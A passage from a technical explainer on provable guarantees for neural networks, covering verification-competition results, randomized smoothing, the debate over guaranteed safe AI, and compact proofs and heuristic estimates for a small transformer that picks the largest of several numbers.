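| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Networks that are provably robust to changes of two brightness levels are roughly ten percentage points less accurate, and those provably robust to eight levels are nearly forty points less accurate. Part of this loss comes from robustness itself, since networks trained to resist attacks, but not to be provably robust, also lose some accuracy.

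The proofs are fairly tight. The first network robustly classifies between 66.0% and 72.6% of images, depending on the undecided cases, so the proved figure is at least 91% of the true one. For the wider version, that guarantee falls to 81%. The wider network is more accurate and might well be more robust, but α,β-CROWN proved less about it because it ran out of time on more than twice as many images. Across all six networks, the undecided cases alone took about 35 days of computing.

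These results are evidence against a sweeping form of the claim that trained networks have no short proofs. Networks with millions of possible cancellations can have useful proofs if developers train them with the proof in mind. But the comparison shows that this training sacrifices a lot of accuracy, leaving it at 57% on ten classes.

### Randomized smoothing

A different technique, randomized smoothing, gets a robustness guarantee without examining the weights at all. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its standard form in 2019. Add normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value in an image, and let the smoothed classifier give whichever label the network produces most often. If the most common label at x₀ has probability p > 1/2, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance of

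R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, and distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes.

The proof covers every classifier that has the same probability p at x₀. Among these, the label is easiest to change when the classifier's decision boundary is flat. Moving the image a distance d straight toward that boundary lowers the label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above 1/2 while d < R. The bound assumes the worst about the network's internals, but it is still useful because averaging over noise limits how quickly any classifier's label probabilities can change.

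In practice, one has to estimate p by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies of an image all receive the same label, then p is above 0.9999 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 3.8σ. A proof would not have the remaining 0.1% chance of error. The estimate takes 100,000 runs of the network, however complicated its weights are, so the total computation grows only in proportion to the computation for a single run.

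The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, which has to recognize noisy images and loses accuracy as σ increases. It also weakens for larger images when an adversary can alter every value, because changing each of d values by ε moves the image a distance of ε√d. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. That covers changes of up to 2.7 brightness levels in every value of a CIFAR-10 image, but only 0.4 of a level in one of VGG-16's images, which have 150,528 values.

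### One image or every input

A local robustness proof covers only the images in a small range around one image. At ε = 2/255, the range around a CIFAR-10 image contains about one in 10^5251 of all possible images of that size, so even proofs for 10,000 test images cover a negligible fraction of the total. Researchers who expect a network to be provably robust on 66% of new photographs are extrapolating from the test images by ordinary sampling, because the proofs for individual ranges don't establish that figure.

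Verifiers can prove claims about entire input spaces when a network has few inputs. In one set of VNN-COMP problems, verifiers check whether a safety condition for a control system holds in every state within fixed limits. The networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 weights. Three tools solved all twelve problems, proving the condition in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

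Even to state that an image classifier is accurate on all inputs, we need a rule that gives the correct label for each one, and nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a cat. A proof can address accuracy on every input when a formula defines the right answer, as it does for a network that picks the largest of several numbers.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs of far broader claims. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposed building AI systems from three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system safe according to both. Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI program at the British research agency ARIA aimed to have a capable AI produce a solution along with a proof that a simpler program could check. The proof would be about the solution, so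 nobody would have to prove anything about the weights of the AI that found it.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects to several versions of this idea, although he likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other safety methods. He maintains Hypothesis, a software testing library used by about a million developers. He argues that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. He adds that proofs often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers, which can make their conclusions irrelevant.

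The competition supports him on both counts. Two years after his talk, its largest listed network was still less than a tenth the size of the models he had in mind, and the claims about it were local. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, and that a counterexample very close to the boundary can appear or disappear depending on how the software rounds. The tool PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, so this problem can be solved.

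A proof about a small solution avoids the problem of size, but Hatfield-Dodds thinks it only moves the difficulty into the world model, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans. That would require a complete theory of what any piece of DNA does in the body, which he considers far beyond present science. He would rather people list the possible dangers and examine each one directly.

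A set of language problems in VNN-COMP illustrates this gap on a small scale. The problems check whether a classifier recognizes, for example, when a user is asking if a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks the network of about 4,000 weights that classifies them. Each claim covers a box around the numbers for a sentence and some automatically generated variants of it. Two tools solved all 1,080 problems, but their proofs don't cover the language model, and a user could phrase the question in a way that falls outside every box.

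Hatfield-Dodds broadly favors using AI to write verified software, but doubts that this can replace general-purpose AI. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit programs at the tasks it does best. He also thinks that a restriction to AI tools would be unstable, because anyone could turn a tool into an agent by asking it in a loop what to do next.

ARC also considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long run, but its objection is that worst-case error terms ruin the bounds, a problem that faster computers and a perfect world model would not fix. It still wants assurance about how a network will behave in untested situations, which verification is supposed to provide.

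Results from verifying image classifiers only partly fit ARC's reasoning. Bounds do loosen as they pass through more layers, and tightening them by splitting the problem into cases can take exponentially long. But tools such as α,β-CROWN don't use information about what a network's units are for. They apply the same relaxations and splitting rules to a unit that detects an edge as to one that does nothing useful. When such a tool runs out of time, this shows that a general-purpose search took too long. The network may still have a much shorter proof that uses an understanding of how it works.

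## A transformer that picks the largest of four numbers: proof strategies compared

Gross and colleagues set out to write proofs that use an understanding of the network. They chose a very small network because formal verification takes a lot of work even for ordinary software, and they first wanted to know whether anyone could prove facts about a network's overall behavior faster than by trying every input. The network's task is to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The proofs cover all 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

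Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks on this task, each from a different random start. Each network was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible sequences, and training took under an hour on one processor. On average, the trained networks answer 99.92% of all possible sequences correctly. The researchers studied one network closely, then took measurements on the other 150 to confirm that they work the same way.

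### Attention and copying

The networks are transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, with most of the usual parts removed. Each has a single layer, a single "attention head" and about 8,300 weights. It handles a sequence in five steps:

1. Each of the 64 possible numbers, called tokens, has its own learned list of 32 values. The network looks up the lists for the four tokens and adds to each a second list that depends on the token's position.
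2. It compares the list at the last position with the lists at all four positions, which gives each position an attention score.
3. It raises e to each score and divides by the total, a step called softmax. The results are four positive weights that add up to 1.
4. It transforms the four lists with two matrices, takes their weighted average and adds this to the list at the last position.
5. A final matrix turns the result into 64 output scores, one for each possible answer. The highest score determines the answer.

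The matrices in step 2 form the QK circuit, which determines how much weight each position gets and is named after its "query" and "key" matrices. The OV circuit, named after the "output" and "value" matrices in step 4, determines how a token changes the output scores when it gets weight. The last token also affects the output scores through the direct path, which bypasses attention.

Because nothing else happens in between, we can multiply the matrices together in advance and describe the network with five tables. The first, 64 by 64, lists the attention score for each possible pair of last token and attended token. The second, also 64 by 64, lists how much each attended token raises the score of each possible answer. A third of the same size covers the direct path, and two small ones cover the effects of position.

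In the trained networks, the attention score hardly depends on the last token. It rises by about 1.24 whenever the attended token increases by 1, so each token gets e^1.24, or about 3.4, times the weight of a token smaller by 1. In the sequence 50, 12, 47, 3, the token 50 gets 41 times the weight of 47 and about 98% of the total. The OV circuit then copies the attended token to the output. Attending to 50 raises the score for the answer 50 by about 22 more than it raises the score for the average wrong answer. Copying is unreliable for tokens up to about 6, but only one sequence in 7,000 contains nothing larger.

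The other three tables make little difference. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of position on attention to zero, average accuracy changed by at most 0.01 percentage points.

### Pessimal ablation

Interpretability researchers often test a part of a network by ablation, which means setting it to zero. They also replace parts with their average value or their value on another input. If the network still works, the part was probably unimportant. However, this is evidence about the altered network, and the original might still contain an unlucky combination of small effects that the test removed.

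A proof has to use the pessimal ablation described earlier, which gives the unexplained parts their most damaging possible values. If the answer is still right with those values, it must also be right with the actual ones.

The core of each proof is a program that computes the bound from the weights. It sorts the sequences into groups and, for each group, computes a stand-in that is at least as unfavorable to the right answer as every sequence in the group. If the right answer still scores highest for the stand-in, the program counts the whole group as correct; otherwise, it counts the whole group as wrong. The bound is the number of sequences counted as correct divided by the total.

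The accompanying argument holds for any weights, so the bound would still be true if the researchers had misunderstood their network, but it would probably be close to zero. Understanding the network helps them choose groups and stand-ins that loosen the bound only slightly.

Jason Gross, who led the project, told Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that he started by setting a limit on the proof's length. He would decide, for example, that the number of steps could grow no faster than the cube of the vocabulary size. That limited the steps he could use for each part of the network, and he looked for the case distinctions that captured the most variation within that limit.

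### Brute force

The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. By the paper's estimate, this takes 2^47 operations, or about 140 trillion. Gross says it takes a minute or a minute and a half. He and his colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because running this proof was not feasible for longer ones.

Stopping early shortens the proof and requires no understanding of the network. Running the network on half of the sequences proves a lower bound of about 50% on its accuracy, and running it on 1% of them proves a bound of about 1%. A proof that uses understanding of the network should prove a higher bound with the same number of operations.

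### Why three distinct tokens are enough

The second proof, which Gross and colleagues call cubic, checks only sequences with at most three distinct tokens: the largest, the last and one other. They call these pure sequences. The network is right on a sequence if it is right on every pure sequence that can be formed from it without changing the largest or last token.

This works because attention takes a weighted average. Consider one wrong answer and its lead over the right one, which has to be negative for the network to be correct. Each token pushes the lead up or down, and the attention weights determine how much each push counts. Suppose a sequence contains the largest token twice, once in the last position, plus two smaller tokens x and y. Before we divide by the total, let the relative weights and pushes be:

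| Token | Relative weight | Push on the wrong answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 1 | −20 |
| x | 0.3 | +10 |
| y | 0.1 | +25 |

With x and y both present, the attention head's contribution to the lead is

(−20 − 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 25) / (1 + 1 + 0.3 + 0.1) = −34.5/2.4 ≈ −14.4.

If we replace y with a second x, we get −34/2.6, or about −13.1. If we replace x with a second y, we get −35/2.2, or about −15.9. The mixed sequence gives −34.5/2.4, whose numerator and denominator are each halfway between those of the other two fractions. A fraction formed this way always lies between the other two. So if the wrong answer loses with two x's and with two y's, it also loses with one of each.

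The actual proof must also account for position, since a token gets slightly more attention in some positions than in others. This changes the proportions in which the two fractions mix, but the result still lies between them. Gross and colleagues prove that if the positions are ranked by how much attention they get, the worst arrangement of the smaller tokens puts equal ones next to each other, so the program needs to check only two arrangements. It bounds the effect of position on copying separately, by always assuming the worst position.

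The proof has to use the fact that the network's attention scores favor larger tokens. A simpler argument would allow the attention weights to take any values. A weighted average is at its worst when all the weight falls on the worst item, so this argument would have to cover the case where all the weight falls on a smaller token. The network would give the wrong answer in that case, and the bound would be 0%.

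For example, there are 3 × 50² = 7,500 sequences whose largest token is 50, whose last token is 20, and whose other three positions hold one 50 and two smaller tokens. The program runs 50 checks, one for each token below 50, with that token used for both smaller tokens. If 48 tokens pass, the network must be correct on every sequence whose two smaller tokens are both among those 48, which certifies 3 × 48² = 6,912 sequences. The program counts the other 588 as wrong because each contains at least one of the two failing tokens, although the network may well get most of them right.

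This takes about 179,000 checks over all choices of tokens. The program also computes the five tables once and reuses them. The paper estimates the total at 2^25 operations, about four million times fewer than brute force, and reports an average accuracy bound of 95.3%. A brute-force check that stopped after 2^25 operations would give an accuracy bound well under 0.01%.

### Proofs that consider only pairs of tokens

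The next proofs don't check every combination of three tokens, so Gross and colleagues call them sub-cubic. They have to merge cases that the cubic proof handled separately, and each merger requires another worst-case choice.

One merger groups all sufficiently small tokens together. In the network that the researchers studied closely, copying the largest token typically puts the right answer at least 7 ahead, and a token's worst push toward a wrong answer is typically about 43. A token one below the largest gets about a third as much weight, which reduces the push to around 13, but that could still outweigh a lead of 7. The push falls to about 1.1 for a token three below the largest and about 0.3 for a token four below. So if every smaller token is at least a few steps below the largest, it hardly matters which tokens they are, and the program can assume the worst one.

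The program must be given the minimum gap for each case. Gross and colleagues found these gaps by a search that took longer than the brute-force proof, but the proof length includes only the work of checking them. The gaps are usually between 1 and 5. The program counts a sequence as wrong if one of its smaller tokens falls inside the gap, which happens in about 6.9% of all sequences.

Another way to merge cases is to handle parts of the network separately. The direct path depends on the last token, while the copied score depends on the largest one. The program finds the worst direct-path contribution over all last tokens and adds it to each copied score, rather than computing the sum for every pair of tokens.

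Separate worst cases can be very wasteful when two parts of the network depend on the same token. Gross and colleagues recover much of the loss with what they call the mean+diff trick. Suppose we want the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), where each variable can be 1 or 2:

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x, y) for x = 1, 2 | −9, −10 | 11, 10 |
| g(y, z) for z = 1, 2 | 10, 12 | −10, −4 |

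The smallest sum across all eight combinations is 0. Minimizing f and g separately gives a lower bound of −10 + (−10) = −20. This bound is valid but very loose, because f is smallest when y = 1 and g is smallest when y = 2, and y can't be both.

Since g depends mainly on y, we can split it into its average over z and the deviation from that average. The averages are 11 for y = 1 and −7 for y = 2. Adding these averages to f gives a minimum of −10 + 11 = 1 for y = 1 and 10 − 7 = 3 for y = 2, so the smaller is 1. The most negative deviation is −10 − (−7) = −3, so the new bound is 1 − 3 = −2, which is much closer to the true minimum of 0.

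With 64 tokens, trying every combination of three variables takes 262,144 sums, while the trick requires considering at most two variables at a time. It works well in these networks because attention barely depends on the last token, so averaging over the last token loses little. The trick raises the average accuracy certified by the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%, with practically the same number of operations.

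### Low-rank and quadratic versions

The sub-cubic proof still multiplies out the large tables, and Gross and colleagues tried to avoid this too. The attention table is a product of four matrices, but it is very nearly rank one: each entry is close to the product of one number for its row and one for its column. So 128 numbers describe the table almost as well as its 4,096 entries. The row numbers are all about equal, because the last token hardly matters, and the column numbers rise steadily with the size of the attended token.

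A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size, shows how good the approximation is. The largest piece has size 7,800 on average, and the second has size 13.

The low-rank proofs compute the largest pieces exactly and bound what remains. To bound the remainder of a product AB without multiplying it out, they use the inequality

(largest difference within row r of AB) ≤ Σ |A_rk| × (largest difference within row k of B).

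Only differences within a row matter, because adding the same amount to all four attention scores leaves the attention weights unchanged. Summing absolute values gives the worst case, because it allows no cancellation between terms. The quadratic proofs apply this inequality repeatedly along the chain of matrices, so the work on the attention table grows only in proportion to the number of model parameters.

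Altogether there are 102 strategies. Two are the brute-force and cubic proofs. The other 100 combine ten ways of bounding the remainder of the attention table, five ways of handling the direct path, and the choice of whether to use the mean+diff trick. These are the average results over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
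| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.953 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank attention | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |
| Low-rank direct path | 2^21 | 0.633 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | 2^21 | 0.610 | 2^13 |
| Quadratic attention | 2^21 | 0.316 | 2^12 |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | 2^21 | 0.283 | 2^13 |

If the low-rank proof for the direct path bounds the remainder using only the size of its largest piece, instead of the row inequality, the proved accuracy falls from 63.3% to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

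Below the sub-cubic proof, the bounds get much worse, falling from 70.2% to 28.3%, but the operation counts hardly change. For vocabulary size v, sequence length k and lists of width d, brute force grows like v^(k+1)kd and the cubic proof like v³k². All the shorter proofs include a term v²d for multiplying out the copying table, which nobody found a way to avoid. At v = 64 and d = 32, that term and the fixed overheads outweigh any savings from the low-rank methods. The quadratic proofs are therefore shorter only in that their work on attention and the direct path would grow more slowly in a larger network.

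The loss comes from tiny remainders in the four attention matrices. A prover who doesn't multiply these remainders together must assume they combine in the worst way.

### Longer sequences

Each additional token multiplies the number of sequences, and so the length of the brute-force proof, by 64. Gross told Filan that checking every sequence of 20 tokens would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4. The paper's own estimate is far higher, at 2^148 operations. That is about 2^70, or a billion trillion, times the computation used to train the earlier model GPT-3.

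The other proofs grow much more slowly with sequence length because they always consider combinations of just two or three tokens. Gross and colleagues applied the same strategies to another 604 networks, trained on sequences of 5, 10 or 20 tokens and, in one case, on a vocabulary of 128. "Shortest" refers to the quadratic treatment of both attention and the direct path.

| Sequence length | Vocabulary | Operations, brute force | Operations, cubic | Accuracy | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound | Shortest bound |
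|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 0.999 | 0.953 | 0.702 | 0.283 |
| 5 | 64 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.705 | 0.335 |
| 10 | 64 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 0.999 | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.390 |
| 10 | 128 | 2^96 | 2^31 | 0.997 | 0.882 | 0.622 | 0.384 |
| 20 | 64 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.561 | 0.321 |

For sequences of 5 or more tokens, the accuracy column is estimated by sampling because the brute-force proof was infeasible to run. The cubic bounds are proved, and the program computes them in under two minutes for sequences of 5, 10 and 20 tokens. At 20 tokens, it certifies that the average network is right on at least 88.4% of about 10^36 sequences.

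This is a counterexample to any claim that trained networks have no useful proofs much shorter than brute force. But the gap between the cubic bound and the model's accuracy grows with input length, from about 5 percentage points at 4 tokens to 11 at 20. Whether the cubic proof counts as short also depends on the standard. The Alignment Research Center's standard is an argument about as large as the network itself, whereas with four tokens the cubic proof takes about 4,000 operations per weight, and even the sub-cubic proof takes about 250.

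### Proof length and understanding

Gross and colleagues conclude that compact proofs both require and provide an understanding of the network. They measure that understanding by a proof's unexplained dimensionality, which is the number of values that would still have to be observed to describe the network's behavior fully, assuming that the structure used in the proof is right. The brute-force proof uses no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 64^4 sequences, or 2^30 values. The cubic proof leaves only the 12,800 entries of the five tables, or about 2^14 values.

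Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs generally leave fewer values unexplained. This supports the first half of the conclusion, but only for proofs that one team thought of, so it doesn't rule out a short proof that doesn't depend on understanding the network. Gross made a stronger claim to Filan, that finding proofs of reasonable size is "in some sense" "understanding-complete", meaning that anyone who could find them would have to understand the network.

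A bound's tightness depends on how accurate the understanding behind the proof is. Low-rank proofs of the same length give tighter bounds for networks whose attention tables are closer to rank one. For one family of proofs, the ratio of the largest piece to the second largest accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks. The effect is small, though, since a network whose ratio is one standard deviation above average gains only about 2.6 percentage points.

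When we compare all the strategies together, the relation reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Proofs that use more understanding also compress the network more, and compression loses detail. But among proofs of similar length, a more faithful account of the network gives a tighter bound.

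The second half of the conclusion, that proofs provide understanding, has less support. One can learn about a network by trying every strategy and seeing which gives the best bound. For example, replacing each row of the direct-path table with the average row barely affects the bound, which indicates that the direct path hardly depends on the last token. But the researchers could already see this in the table, and they acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

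Gross told Filan that the project started as an attempt to get proofs about networks and turned into a way of grading explanations. He is thinking of a future where AI systems write the explanations. People may struggle to judge whether a plausible label for a neuron is right, but a proof's length and the bound it establishes are hard to fake.

### Limits of the study

These networks lack MLPs, the nonlinear layers that hold many of a language model's weights. Later studies of modular addition had to deal with such a layer. The networks also lack layer normalization, which rescales the values between layers. Gross and colleagues leave open whether their approach can handle larger models. They expect this to depend largely on whether interpretability itself can handle them, since a proof must start from a faithful account of the network.

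Even in this small network, the researchers couldn't bound the copying circuit without multiplying it out. The circuit's table has to give each of 64 tokens its own answer, but the information passes through lists of only 32 values, so the copying can't be exact. The network still copies well enough, and the researchers don't fully understand how. They think this is part of the reason they couldn't find such a bound.

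The proofs also treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers. Gross and colleagues describe what a proof about rounding would need to establish and expect existing methods to suffice, but they didn't write that proof. The percentages assume that every sequence is equally likely. Because the program handles each group of sequences separately, one can weight the groups differently to match another distribution, or ask for a guarantee that no bad input exists. The argument stays valid, but the bound could be much worse if the important inputs fall in groups that the program counts as wrong.

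Gross nevertheless said in the interview that he had found no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. The biggest problems he named involve randomness, especially many small values that roughly average out to zero and do nothing useful. He was advising projects that tried to remove this noise by training the network further, so that a prover would have less noise to bound.

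## Leftover noise in the largest-of-four transformer and why it defeats short proofs

The noise that Gross wants to remove is easiest to see in the table of attention scores, which is the product of four weight matrices,

T = E₁ × Q × Kᵀ × E₂ᵀ,

where E₁ and E₂ hold the lists of 32 values for the last token and the attended token, and Q and K are the query and key matrices, each 32 by 32. The small ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places.

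The largest rank-one piece of this table gives larger tokens higher scores. It has size 7,800, and the next largest has size 13. Gross and colleagues found no particular pattern in what was left, and Gross told Filan that he thinks removing it improves the network.

A proof about the original network still has to show that the leftovers never add up to something harmful. The risk depends on their size compared with the main effect. An entry of T rises by about 7 each time the attended token increases by 1. The network divides every score by √32, which turns this 7 into the 1.24 given earlier. Leftovers much smaller than 7 therefore have less effect than increasing the attended token by 1.

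### Splitting the four matrices

A computer can find the leftovers exactly by multiplying the four matrices, which takes about 260,000 multiplications. That is very little work, but it grows faster than the number of weights, so the quadratic proofs can't use it and have to go another way:

1. Write each matrix as a rank-one main part plus a remainder, so that the table becomes (A + a)(B + b)(C + c)(D + d), with capitals for the main parts.
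2. Expand this into 16 products. ABCD contains no remainder, and the other 15 contain at least one.
3. Compute every product that contains a main part. A rank-one matrix is a column times a row, so one can multiply the column and the row separately through the neighboring matrices, which is cheap. This settles 14 of the 15 products exactly.
4. Bound the last product, abcd, which has no rank-one factor to make it cheap.

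Gross and colleagues took two pieces out of each E matrix instead of one. This gave 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 products, of which they could compute 35 exactly. All the difficulty comes from the last product, R, which multiplies the four remainders together. These remainders look like noise in plots.

### Bounds on the product of the remainders

Only differences within a row of the table affect attention, so the proof needs a limit on the largest difference between two entries in the same row of R. Gross and colleagues tried several ways to find one. The results below are for the network they studied most closely. Where they also report averages over all 151 networks, the averages are similar. The last column divides the bound by 7 to convert it into steps between neighboring tokens.

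| Method | Bound | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out R and find the largest difference | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out R and double its largest entry | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Multiply three remainders, then use the row inequality once | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply out R and use its largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four remainders | 43 | 6 |
| Use the row inequality at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
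| Multiply the norms of the four remainders | 2,732 | 390 |

The largest singular value of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. Subtracting one entry in a row from another is the same as multiplying the row by a vector with one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the difference is at most √2 times the largest singular value. R's largest singular value is about 7.6. The four remainders have largest singular values of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, whose product is about 30. This is four times too high because the product would be exact only if the vector each matrix stretches most came out pointing in the direction the next matrix stretches most.

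The norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is quick to compute and never smaller than the largest singular value, but usually much larger. The norms of the four remainders are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10. Their product is 1,932, and multiplying it by √2 gives the useless bound in the last row.

The row inequality, which adds up absolute values, does much better, but its error compounds with each use. Using it once raises the bound from 1.85 to 5.67, a factor of about 3. Using it for all three multiplications gives 97, about 52 times the true figure. Each multiplication adds up 32 terms, so ignoring square-root cancellation can loosen the bound by a factor of about √32, or 5.7, each time. With 10,000 terms, the factor would be 100.

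With a bound of 97, the program has to allow for leftovers that favor a smaller token by the equivalent of roughly 14 steps. Even without leftovers, a smaller token has to be about four steps below the largest before its push toward a wrong answer stops mattering. So the program can prove the answer correct only when every smaller token is at least 18 below the largest, which is true of about 29% of sequences. This rough estimate is close to the average accuracy of 31.6% that Gross and colleagues proved with their quadratic treatment of attention.

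In the network the paper studies most closely, replacing the bound of 5.67 with the bound of 97, while keeping the same low-rank treatment of the direct path, lowers the proved accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%. The paper's main text calls the result of compounding these errors a trivial bound. That description slightly understates the row inequality, which still certifies nearly five million sequences.

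### The same norms with random signs

Presuming independence turns the worst calculation in the table into a good estimate. Suppose the entries of the four remainders have unrelated signs and are spread fairly evenly. When we multiply two such matrices, the cross terms in the squared norm average out to zero, and the norm of the product is about the product of the norms divided by √32. R involves three multiplications, so the estimate is

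1,932 / √(32 × 32 × 32) = 1,932 / 181 ≈ 10.7.

The measured norm of R is about 12. The worst-case bound is about 160 times too high, and this estimate is about 11% too low. Both start from the same four numbers, which take only about 6,000 multiplications to compute.

The presumption is less accurate for the quantity the proof needs. If the entries of R were independent normal variables with a norm of 10.7, the largest difference within any row would be about 1, but the actual value is 1.85. Some entries are therefore larger than this model predicts, perhaps because some rows of the remainders are larger than others or because training left correlations in them. This error of about a factor of two is still much smaller than the error of a factor of 52.

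This part of the network clearly illustrates premises 2 and 4 of the argument against proofs. The worst case is far from the true value, while a one-line estimate is close. But this doesn't show that there is no short proof, because multiplying out the matrices proves the exact figure of 1.85. At this size, that multiplication doesn't noticeably lengthen the whole proof, since the part about copying the largest token already requires a full table of its own.

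### Nonlinear layers

Filan asked Gross what was wrong with simply multiplying the matrices, since that takes much less computation than trying every input. Gross agreed that the multiplication isn't that bad, even for a large network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. He said the real difficulty comes when a network has nonlinear functions between its matrices.

Consider two matrices with a layer of ReLUs between them. For an input x, the output is

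W₂ × ReLU(W₁x) = W₂ × D(x) × W₁ × x,

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. So the matrices have a different product for each pattern of on and off units. A layer of 32 ReLUs allows up to 2^32 patterns, or more than four billion, while the network that picks the largest of four numbers has only 16.8 million inputs. It would be quicker to run the network on all of them.

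The same switching can break a cancellation the prover has already established. Suppose 32 small terms add up to almost zero when every unit is on. An input that turns off half the units leaves 16 terms, which may not cancel. The prover would have to check every on/off pattern that can occur or find a reason the terms cancel in all of them. In an attention-only network, the prover can always avoid compounding errors by multiplying out, but a nonlinear layer removes that option.

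Additional layers cause another problem because the number of routes from input to output grows exponentially. Information can pass through a layer's attention head or go around it, so a network with L layers of one head each has at least 2^L routes. Slides from an October 2024 talk on *Compact Proofs* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) list both this growth and the noise as open problems.

### Wu's heuristic estimate

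ARC wanted to see how well a heuristic explanation would do on the same kind of transformer. Gabriel Wu described such an explanation in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) while visiting ARC. His network has the same design and width of 32, but it reads ten different numbers between 1 and 64. He estimated its soft accuracy, the average probability it assigns to the right answer after a softmax turns its output scores into probabilities.

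The estimator tracks the distribution of each quantity in the network. It divides the distribution into ten equally likely bins and stores the average value in each. To add two quantities, it presumes they are independent, adds all 100 pairs of stored values, sorts the sums and groups them into ten new bins. For each possible largest number v, it then works through the network:

1. It finds the distribution of the attention score for v and for a randomly chosen smaller number. Wu multiplies out the weight matrices in advance, so this step is exact apart from the binning.
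2. It estimates the share of attention that v gets, X/(X + Y₁ + … + Y₉), where X is the relative weight of v and the Y's are those of the other nine numbers. It treats all ten as independent.
3. It estimates each output score by adding the contributions from v, from the other numbers and from the direct path, again as if they were independent.
4. It combines the 64 output scores into an estimate of the probability on the right answer.

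The final estimate is an average over v, weighted by how often each v is the largest of ten numbers. The whole calculation took about three seconds on Wu's computer.

The presumptions are not exactly true. The ten numbers are all different, so each one rules out a value for the others. The shares of attention add up to 1, so when v gets more, the other numbers get less. The estimate is still very close, at 0.99992 compared with the network's actual soft accuracy of 0.99990.

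ARC describes the estimator as roughly following the cubic proof, but approximating the error terms that the proof bounds. For networks of this design that read ten numbers, the cubic proof certifies 91.4% accuracy on average and the shortest proof certifies 39.0%, while the true accuracy is about 99.9%. These figures aren't strictly comparable with Wu's, because he used another network, did not allow repeated numbers and measured soft accuracy. But these differences are unlikely to explain why the cubic proof falls more than eight percentage points short while the estimate is off by 0.002 points.

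An almost perfect network is also an easy test, because an estimate can be accurate just by treating the main mechanism as working. Wu's estimate of the probability of a wrong answer is 0.8 in 10,000, and the true value is 1.0 in 10,000. To make the test harder, he added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight, and he repeated this 100 times. On these damaged networks, the estimates followed the true soft accuracy but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more bins always lowered the estimate, so the coarse binning probably accounts for some of the error.

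We can learn little about the noise in R from Wu's results. His estimator multiplies out the matrices as the cubic proof does, so the number of steps grows as the cube of the vocabulary size if the network's width grows with the vocabulary. The independence he assumes is mostly between quantities that vary from input to input, and he never has to guess how four remainders combine.

Wu also doubted that his argument would count as a good explanation under surprise accounting, ARC's own measure. By that measure, an explanation's total surprise should be no larger than the amount of selection that produced the behavior, which he took to be roughly the number of weights. He hadn't done the full calculation, but he strongly suspected that his argument exceeded this limit, and he wasn't sure that any revision could bring it under. He also didn't know how to apply the estimator to a single input,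 which he would need to do to detect unusual behavior. ARC's *AlgZoo* later used mechanistic estimates of accuracy to assess how well ARC understands other small networks.

Sometimes a proof can use independence too. *Using the probabilistic method to bound the performance of toy transformers* derives a lower bound on the probability that a similar network answers correctly. For each possible largest token, it adds the probabilities that each wrong answer outscores the right one. This sum is at least the probability that one or more of them outscore it, and is only slightly larger if two rarely do so at once. The method works best on long sequences, where listing the failures is impractical. The proof can assume that tokens in a random sequence are independent because the task defines them that way, but it can't make a similar assumption about the weights, which are fixed numbers.

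### Ways to remove or tame the noise

The October 2024 talk proposed three ways to deal with the noise: heuristic arguments, sampling, and fine-tuning. Gross's later projects were trying fine-tuning, which means training the model further.

Fine-tuning would be more effective because the row inequality multiplies the sizes of all four remainders, so reductions in each would compound. Halving each remainder would divide the bound by 16, from 97 to about 6, close to the best bound that Gross and colleagues got by multiplying three of the remainders.

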